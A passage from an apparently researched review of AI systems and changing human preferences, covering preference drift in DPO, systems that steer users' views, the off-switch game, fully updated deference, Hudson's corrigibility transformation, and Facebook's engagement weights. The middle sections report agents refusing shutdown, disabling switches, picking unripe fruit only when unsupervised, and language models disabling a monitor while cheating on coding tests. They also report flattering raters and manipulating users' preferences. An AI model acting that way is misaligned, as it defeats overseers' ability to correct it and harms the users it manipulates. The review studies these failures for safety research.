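B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. With 8 parameters, 100 steps and a drift of at most 2, the discount γ is 0.95. If the drift could be four times as large, γ falls to 0.90. To choose the discount, developers therefore need to know roughly how far preferences can move. The guarantee also improves slowly with more data. Halving the limit on regret takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as many.

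The researchers tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and had one reward model label the early ones and another label the rest. They measured how often the trained policy ranked new pairs of answers the same way as the second reward model. Non-stationary DPO, with a discount of 0.95 per step, beat ordinary DPO by up to about 20 percentage points. The advantage was largest when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. The timing probably matters because after a switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons have the new labels, but the discount gives them about 65% of the weight. When there was no switch, the two methods did equally well.

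They also simulated gradual drift with survey questions on global issues, moving the preferred answers step by step from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO matched the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made little difference.

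Discounting too quickly caused little harm in these experiments. In a synthetic task, final accuracy was similar for discounts from 0.5 to 0.9, although lower values needed more training steps. That task had only eight parameters and 20 comparisons per step, so even fast discounting probably left enough data. In another experiment, Son and colleagues set the discount from the date of the switch, which developers would not normally know.

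The method cannot distinguish a considered change of mind from noise because it uses only the date of each comparison. The tests counted the latest labels as correct by design. If people were tired when they answered in the later kidney sessions, discounting older answers would train the system on the tired ones.

### Inferring a reward from recent choices and response times

Developers could avoid retraining by having a model infer a person's current preferences from a few recent choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. The model receives several of a person's comparisons and predicts the next one. When the person's preferences change, developers only have to replace the old examples with newer ones.

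A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network can't correct for this, however many choices it receives, because it applies one fixed linear conversion to quantities whose relationship is nonlinear. The proof covers only that network, though they call the limitation fundamental. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores directly to enough varied choices recovers the strength of a preference, since people choose more consistently when they care more.

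Their remedy is to record response times as well. They assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other, and that a stronger preference gets there sooner. This leads to

difference in reward = ½ × average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Suppose a person picks the first option 88% of the time, so the average choice is 0.76, and takes 0.19 time units on average. The difference in reward is then 2. If the person picks it 62% of the time and takes 0.245 units, the difference is 0.5.

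In simulated data, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, for familiar kinds of people. In real data from 42 people choosing between risky pairs of foods, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for people left out of training, using 16 example choices.

The number of examples determines how quickly the model can follow a change. With four examples and response times, accuracy in the food data was 60.5%, about 10 points lower than with 16. But if a person changed their mind four choices ago, 12 of the 16 examples reflect the old view. Sun and colleagues studied adaptation to new people, so they did not test how the model adapts when one person's judgments change.

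Response times could help with some kinds of noise. A slow answer suggests a close call, so the system could give less weight to a change in it. The kidney study partly fits this, since slower people were also less stable. But the least stable group answered faster than people whose answers varied around a settled rule. The formula would also treat a quick, careless answer as a strong preference and a long, careful reconsideration as a weak one. The system therefore can't identify a considered change of mind from response times alone.

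### Updating after a shock in simulated norms

A simulation makes it possible to vary the speed of updating while everything else stays the same. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Sixty numbers represent a person's values, and another 60 represent the values that work best in the person's surroundings. The assistant keeps its own record of the person's values and updates it at every step:

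new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × current values

The learning rate λ sets how quickly old values lose weight, which is another way of discounting the past. A λ of 0.05 gives old values the same relative weights as a discount of 0.95 per step. In the model, people adjust to their surroundings and neighbours, and the assistant also pulls them towards its record of their earlier values.

To simulate a shock, the researchers suddenly moved the best values by 0.8 units. They then counted the steps until people's average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when λ was below 0.1 and the assistants had a strong influence on people, because the outdated records slowed people's adjustment. Faster updating greatly reduced the delay.

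Tomašev and colleagues also derive how far the record falls behind when values drift steadily:

lag = drift per step / λ

At the default drift of 0.002 per step, a λ of 0.1 gives a lag of 0.02, and a λ of 0.01 gives a lag of 0.2. Faster updating is always better by this formula, but the simulated assistants observe people's values without error, so the main experiments don't show the downside of updating too fast. The researchers mention only that rapid adjustment might make a real system oscillate.

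That drawback appears once the observations are noisy. Suppose each observation of a single value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The record's random error then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(λ/(2 − λ)). The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared lag and the square of that standard deviation.

| Learning rate λ | Lag behind the drift | Random error | Typical total error |
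|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

In this example, the best learning rate is about 0.11. Doubling the random error in each observation would lower it to about 0.07. The best rate therefore depends on how quickly judgments drift and how noisy the answers are, and developers could estimate both by repeating questions, as the kidney study did. Changed answers within a session are mostly noise. If people change their answers more often between sessions than within them, something else has changed too. A third session would help to distinguish a passing mood, which should reverse, from a new view, which should last.

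Tomašev and colleagues also simulated assistants that update faster the further a person's values are from those that suit the surroundings, so they respond quickly to a shock and slow down afterwards. When the assistant's influence was reduced after a shock but its updating stayed slow, it later pulled people back towards their old values because its record was outdated. Faster updating largely prevented this. But real assistants can't measure the distance that controls the updating speed, and would have to rely on indirect signs.

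Even a system that adapts at the ideal speed could follow a change it shouldn't. The simulation assumes that whatever values suit the surroundings are right, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. They give the example of eroding human rights protections, where keeping to people's earlier values might be safer.

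## Systems that can influence or resist changes to their objective

A system that recommends videos or gives advice for months can change its users' judgments. If developers then update its objective from those judgments, the system has helped to shape its own next objective. Methods for following people's changing judgments usually treat the changes as originating outside the system. A policy can also steer its reward model through the answers it supplies for comparison. A system might instead block an update to keep its present objective.

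### Preferences that depend on the system's actions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states S, actions A, a rule T for how actions lead to new states, and one reward function R. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a whole family of reward functions:

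DR-MDP = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects the person's judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ gives the scores the person would assign in that state. T now gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change both.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and has his original outlook if it left him alone. He scores the two actions as follows.

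| Bob's outlook | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original outlook and the system acts three times. If we score each action by Bob's judgment at the time, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, and never showing them earns 30. Choosing a different judge gives different totals.

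| Whose scores count | Never show | Always show | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Bob at each step | 30 | 100 | Always |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 | Always |

If actions are counted by the scores Bob gives at each step, influencing him earns more points only over three or more steps, because over two steps it earns 0 points and leaving him alone earns 20. If they are counted by his final scores, influencing him earns more even over one step, because the converted Bob gives 100 points to the action that converted him.

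Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy scores best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Adding Bob's outlook to the state and using a single reward function wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because somebody would still have to decide which outlook's standards to use.

Comparing the numbers doesn't settle this either. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for a nudge, while the energised Diana gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for a nudge. Bob's numbers are the same, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

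### What current methods reward

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to these choices, with some simplification. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, so they use the user's current judgment. RLHF for language models is closer to using the final judgment, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

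Developers who train a reward model once and then optimise against it judge the system by the person's initial preferences. This can lock the person into those preferences, though it looks safer because the system can't raise its score by changing them. For example, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system earns 300 points over three steps by always showing him conspiracy material and loses 300 by never showing it. If he lost interest by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to draw him back in. Retraining the reward model later might not help, because the system would have kept Bob interested in conspiracy material and he would ask for more.

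A system whose objective is based on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant whose objective is based on this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes his life and would give it −10 points at every step, but those scores don't count toward the assistant's objective.

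Developers could try to limit influence by changing the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system plans. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for faster ones to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent switch from one to the other. They prove that when the system is scored by current preferences, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal if the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it.

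But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. If it looks only one step ahead, it always chooses clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They measure influence against what would have happened to the person's preferences if the system had done nothing.

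| Objective | How it scores actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By preferences at the start | Can lock preferences in, or change them as it did Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Can't improve on that natural course, and still turns Derek into a poet |
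| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, using only policies that leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
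| ParetoUD | Requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every set of reachable preferences | Often permits only inaction |

The UD in the last name stands for "unambiguous desirability". The system has to choose a policy that passes this test, and it can't choose one if another passing policy does better for some preferences and no worse for the rest. For Diana, always nudging fails the test because her tired self prefers being left alone. If the tired Diana gave a nudge 12 points instead of −100, both selves would prefer nudging to inaction and the trainer could go ahead.

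The researchers also roughly judged what each objective would do in five examples. Every objective except the constrained one and ParetoUD led to behaviour they marked as undesirable in at least one example, and those two would leave Diana on the couch. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. "Inaction" is also hard to define for a recommender, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as the default and concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

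### Is it wrong to convert Bob?

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, the system should convert Bob, because he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores from different times can be added, and that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

The original Bob could also try to protect himself by exaggerating his scores. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 900 = 800 points, and leaving him alone earns 100. He could prevent his conversion by scoring the first showing below −800. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make conversion worthwhile again, and neither has a reason to stop exaggerating.

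The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. In them, the system already knows every set of preferences and how its actions change them, which a real system would have to learn. Because the objectives fail even with this knowledge, Carroll and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more than a lack of information. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of the best way to do it.

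Later work covers parts of the problem. In a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, outdated assistants caused something like lock-in, but the researchers set how much influence the assistants had, whereas Bob's system would learn to use its influence. Researchers who study shutdown and correction leave aside whose preferences should count and ask whether a system would accept a new objective.

### The off-switch game

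A system that pursues a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason. In the game, a robot is designed to bring about what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

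Suppose the delivery robot could take a shortcut through a shared garden. It puts a probability of 70% on the residents welcoming this, which would be worth 10 points to them, and 30% on their hating it, which would cost them 15. Switching off is worth 0. If the residents know what they want and always choose correctly, the robot's options are worth

act immediately: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

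The robot gains 4.5 points by waiting, which is the expected harm that the residents would prevent. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

advantage = the smaller of (chance of good × average gain) and (chance of bad × average harm)

If the person is perfectly rational, this is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

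The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about the action's value. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. For the same reason, a robot loses nothing by planning on the average reward if it can't learn more about its objective. With the off switch, it can learn more from the person's decision.

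### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes switch off a useful robot or let a harmful one continue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model for the chance that the person lets the robot proceed, but replace the difference in rewards with U/β, where U is the action's value to the person and a larger β here means more mistakes. When β is 5, the residents approve a welcome shortcut 88% of the time and stop an unwelcome one 95% of the time.

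| Robot's probability that the shortcut is unwelcome | Act immediately | Wait for perfect residents | Wait for fallible residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.50 | 7.00 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 7.50 | 9.00 | 7.86 |
| 5% | 8.75 | 9.50 | 8.33 |
| 1% | 9.75 | 9.90 | 8.71 |

Once the probability falls below about 8%, the robot expects to do better by ignoring the fallible residents. When it is certain what they want, it has a reason to defer to them only if they never make mistakes. Not deferring can be the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

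If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, for each extra point of value. More uncertainty therefore strengthens the reason to wait, as long as people are more likely to approve better actions.

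Designers have to limit how uncertain they make the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with a noisy reading of a customer's preferences is most useful when its uncertainty matches the quality of the reading. More uncertainty than that gives the robot a stronger reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

Later versions of the game lead to similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also assumes that a robot can't always trust people to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot estimates the person's values from it. The robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but when the person's rationality is limited, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about those values.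 Uncertainty is not sufficient, however. In the 5% row of the table, the robot has some doubt and still does better by acting.

### Fully updated deference

The robot's reason to defer shrinks as it learns. Researchers at MIRI raised this as an objection to the research programme of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. An uncertain robot lets people correct it because they know something that it doesn't. But it may do better still by learning what they know and then acting on its own, and once it has "fully updated" on the evidence, it has no further reason to defer.

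The garden example shows how this could happen before the robot has learned anything. Suppose the robot can disable its off switch, watch how the residents use the garden, and then decide. If watching settles the question, this plan is worth 7 points, as much as deferring to perfect residents and more than the 5.95 from deferring to fallible ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation, because in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information.

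A robot can do without people's corrections if it has correctly learned what they want, but it is dangerous if it has become confident of the wrong objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. People's protests could teach it about colours, but if every objective it considers involves paperclips, no protest could make it doubt that it should make them.

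Defenders of the approach reply that this is a problem with the robot's set of candidate objectives and its way of learning, which designers have to get right anyway. They also say that evidence often fits several objectives equally well, so a careful learner may never become certain. But the robot benefits from waiting for people only if their behaviour or their use of the switch could help it distinguish between the remaining objectives. Changes in people's judgments could also keep the robot uncertain, provided its model allows for such changes.

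The critics' main point holds despite these replies. They want to be able to correct a system exactly when its learning has gone wrong. The system's uncertainty about its objective doesn't guarantee that they can, because the same mistake can corrupt the objective and make the system too sure of it. This is a reason to look for methods that don't depend on what the system believes about people's wishes.

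### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to make almost any goal corrigible. A corrigible goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that people send through designated channels, such as an official shutdown signal. The method doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal or to care about human preferences.

The method first gives the agent a free option to refuse updates, so every action comes in two versions, one that refuses them and one that accepts them. The agent then predicts how much reward each action would earn under the original goal if it refused all updates. It receives this predicted amount as its new reward even if it accepts them, plus a fixed bonus δ for accepting:

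new reward = predicted return of the action if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them

The agent receives the new reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out. The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so it gives no weight to rewards from later actions. The agent can still make sensible long-term plans because the predicted return already accounts for the future.

Suppose an agent earns 32 points for reaching a target ten steps away (the distances are invented), with a discount factor of 0.95. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. A detour that adds four steps takes the agent past a button that disables the tile. Going straight to the target and refusing shutdown is worth 32 × 0.95^10 = 19.2, and the detour is worth 32 × 0.95^14 = 15.6. The last column of the table uses a bonus of 8.

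| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the best plan is to go straight and refuse. If designers removed the option to refuse, pressing the button would become the best plan, since 15.6 is more than 1.9. If they gave the agent a large reward for each shutdown, it would gain by crossing the tile repeatedly until a signal came. The transformed goal avoids both problems. The detour reduces the agent's reward without any benefit, because the predictions are based on the assumption that the agent can refuse without penalty. The agent also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or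 not a signal arrives.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone sends an update, it performs as well as the original. No other corrigible goal scores higher on the original goal when updates leave the agent's goal in place. The agent also has no incentive to resist an interruption partway through an action. Because it receives its reward before the action takes effect, it can't raise that reward by using the action to tamper with its goal.

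### What the transformation assumes

The proofs apply to goals that do not include keeping the goal itself. An agent whose original goal included keeping that goal would still have a reason to protect it.

Refusing an update must also have no downside for the agent, while every other way of preventing one must have at least a small downside. If pressing the button took no extra time, the agent would be indifferent between pressing it and leaving it alone. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting an update channel has at least a slight downside for the agent.

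The claim of equal performance depends on the assumption that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal is. This assumption could fail if people treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects that they would be more willing to cooperate with it. An extension also discourages agents from building other agents that resist updates, but it needs a list of the actions that would create such agents.

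In practice, a neural network has to estimate the predicted returns, and may do so badly. The agent also plans as though it will refuse every update, so it has no incentive to prepare for a shutdown. For example, a robot might start to cross a busy road without considering that someone could switch it off halfway. Hudson relies on the design of the original goal to prevent this kind of harm.

### The gridworld tests

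Hudson first tested agents in a grid with two shutdown tiles, each of which sent a signal 90% of the time. Only one tile belonged to a designated channel. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, but it was meant to disable only the undesignated one and then accept a shutdown from the other. Hudson compared five designs, with 64 training runs each.

| Design | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only the designated tile active |
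|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 1.6% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, and the transformed agents accepted almost every one. When both tiles were active, the agents that could not refuse pressed the button for the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

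The agents offered 128 points for shutting down rarely accepted, even though the target was worth only 32, so they had evidently not learned the best policy for their own reward. All the agents had practised on 512 episodes in which they refused every shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes may have been too few to undo this habit. The transformed reward was easier to learn from in this test, but the other designs might behave differently with more training.

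In the second test, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update 90% of the time. The update replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused the update about 95% of the time. In the grid with the most fruit, agents that couldn't refuse it picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits unsupervised but only 0.3 supervised, so they had learned to pick unripe fruit where nobody would correct them. The transformed agents accepted the update 98% of the time.

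A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well there, at 96%, but the figure fell to 74% when fruit was scarce, compared with 95% for the transformation. Agents with the large reward often passed by a ripe fruit to look for a supervised one that would trigger an update.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models that could disable a monitor while cheating on coding tests. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced the rate of disabling it from 73% to 1%. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor without doing so, which is close to a direct instruction to leave it on. The result shows that the models mostly followed the instruction, but it is little evidence of what they would do after training on the transformed reward.

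The transformation also leaves the original goal's effects on people unchanged. Suppose developers applied it to the recommender that scores actions by Bob's current preferences. Over three steps, always showing conspiracy theories scores 100 points and never showing them scores 30. The transformation would add the same bonus to both totals, so the system would still convert Bob. It would then accept any correction sent through the designated channel, but a converted Bob would be unlikely to ask for one, so somebody else would have to notice the problem and send the update.

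## Revising a social media ranking objective from measured outcomes

Facebook's staff have repeatedly found faults, and corrected some, in the objective behind News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the app. In 2018 the company gave News Feed a new objective called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Journalists later saw internal documents about it, so outsiders can compare the company's predictions with what its researchers measured and what it then changed.

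### The 2018 objective

In January 2018, Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how the ranking would change. It already used reactions, comments and shares. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers.

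Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Fortune (2018) reported that, on an earnings call later that month, he also predicted that people would interact more over time.

In Facebook's case, the true objective was users' well-being and closer relationships, and the proxy was a weighted count of interactions. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the points the company used internally to measure success.

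| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook's models estimated how likely each interaction was, so a much simplified score for a post is

score = sum over interactions of points × predicted probability

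In an example with invented numbers, a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment, so it scores (0.20 × 1) + (0.005 × 30) = 0.35. A post attacking a political party has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 2% chance of a significant comment, so it scores (0.05 × 1) + (0.04 × 5) + (0.02 × 30) = 0.85. The attack ranks higher although it is only a quarter as likely to get a like. Most of its score comes from comments, and the formula gives hostile comments as many points as kind ones.

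### What the company measured

Tests in August 2018 matched part of the forecast, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased.

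Meanwhile, publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had, by its own estimate, gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the new ranking. Neither source was neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018 and the party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own tone.

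Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in a Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, that Facebook's own data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. At five points each, they would have added about 2.1 billion points a week, or 3% of what likes added. They would barely have affected an average over all posts, but they could matter a great deal for the political and health posts where they were concentrated.

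Some people also clicked "angry" to signal that they disliked a post, as Zuckerberg once encouraged users to do, but the formula counted those clicks as a reason to show similar posts more often.

### Changing the weights

Merrill and Oremus trace the weight of the angry reaction through four values.

| Date | Angry reaction, measured in likes | Other reactions and comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Same weight for every emoji reaction |
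| 2018 | 4 | Same weight for every emoji reaction |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Same weight for every emoji reaction |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rose to 2; single-character comments, which had counted as 15 likes, stopped counting |

Staff had proposed a lower weight for anger in July 2019, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply it worldwide. A staff member later wrote that the company had been cautious and chosen not to distinguish between emotions. Another employee raised a reasonable argument for leaving the weight alone, which was that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make people angry.

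After the angry reaction's weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That may be right, but the company changed several weights at about the same time and the article gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to know how much this change contributed. In the invented example, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero lowers the attack's score from 0.85 to 0.65, but the attack still ranks above the photo because of the comments it attracts.

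Facebook also had trouble pushing harmful posts down. It could halve a post's score, which was enough when the score was a typical few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

The weights on reshares proved harder to change. The formula included "downstream MSI", which boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped reduce false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under this rule, the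 company could not correct a fault in MSI if the correction lowered MSI by much.

### Disputed motives and effects

Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever confirmed to the Post in 2021 that the angry reaction's weight was still zero. She said the MSI metric was meant to improve people's experience by favouring conversations between family and friends. The disagreement is mainly about why the company chose this objective and how the objective affected society.

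Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' benefit. According to internal memos and training videos, another reason was that comments, likes and original posts had been declining and staff feared people might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and the choice of points served the aim of keeping people active at least as well as the aim of benefiting them.

Andy Stone, another spokesperson, denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, arguing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His reply doesn't contradict the narrower finding that some political parties said they had become more negative to suit the ranking. The evidence for wider effects is weak. For example, a digital risk firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism,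 but those clashes alone could explain the rise.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president of global affairs, rejected the claim that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes were worse than the problem they solved, but he did not discuss the ranking weights. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the framing of the Post's account and treats the weights as an ordinary engineering decision about new signals that expressed stronger emotions.

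### Engagement against stated preference

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what each Twitter user engages with to what that same user wants to see. The complaints and surveys in the leaked documents don't make this comparison. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

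The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the newest-first ranking, in standard deviations of the newest-first results.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
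| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet people said they wanted the political tweets it showed them less than those they would have seen in time order. As with Facebook's angry reactions, the problem did not show up in the average over all posts, because participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. A thumbs-up in a chatbot is a similar signal, and a similar problem could be missed by looking only at its average.

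Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction came from showing fewer tweets by the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Tweets attacking the opponents stayed about as common. Stated preference is another proxy, and ranking by it may please users while leaving them with a one-sided feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

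The comparison of Twitter's two rankings is fairly strong evidence because each person judged both, and the researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The analysis of the re-sorted feed was exploratory and drew on few tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covers only one point in time.

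### Surveys as part of the objective

Facebook began adding stated preferences to its ranking before this study. According to *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021), it has asked some users since 2019 whether a post was worth their time and used the answers to rank later posts. The company then reconsidered comments and shares, the signals that had received the most points under MSI. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a log that the company kept updating, describes tests that gave these signals less weight for political posts and predicted negative feedback more. People in the tests said in surveys that they saw less of what they did not find valuable. Facebook applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022, and in January 2025 it announced another change in its approach to political content.

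Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Its previous rules for detecting interest had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they marked as matching did not match, according to the viewers. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2% and raised recall, the share of matching videos that the system finds, from 45.4% to 66.1%. The model's score is now one of several inputs to the ranking.

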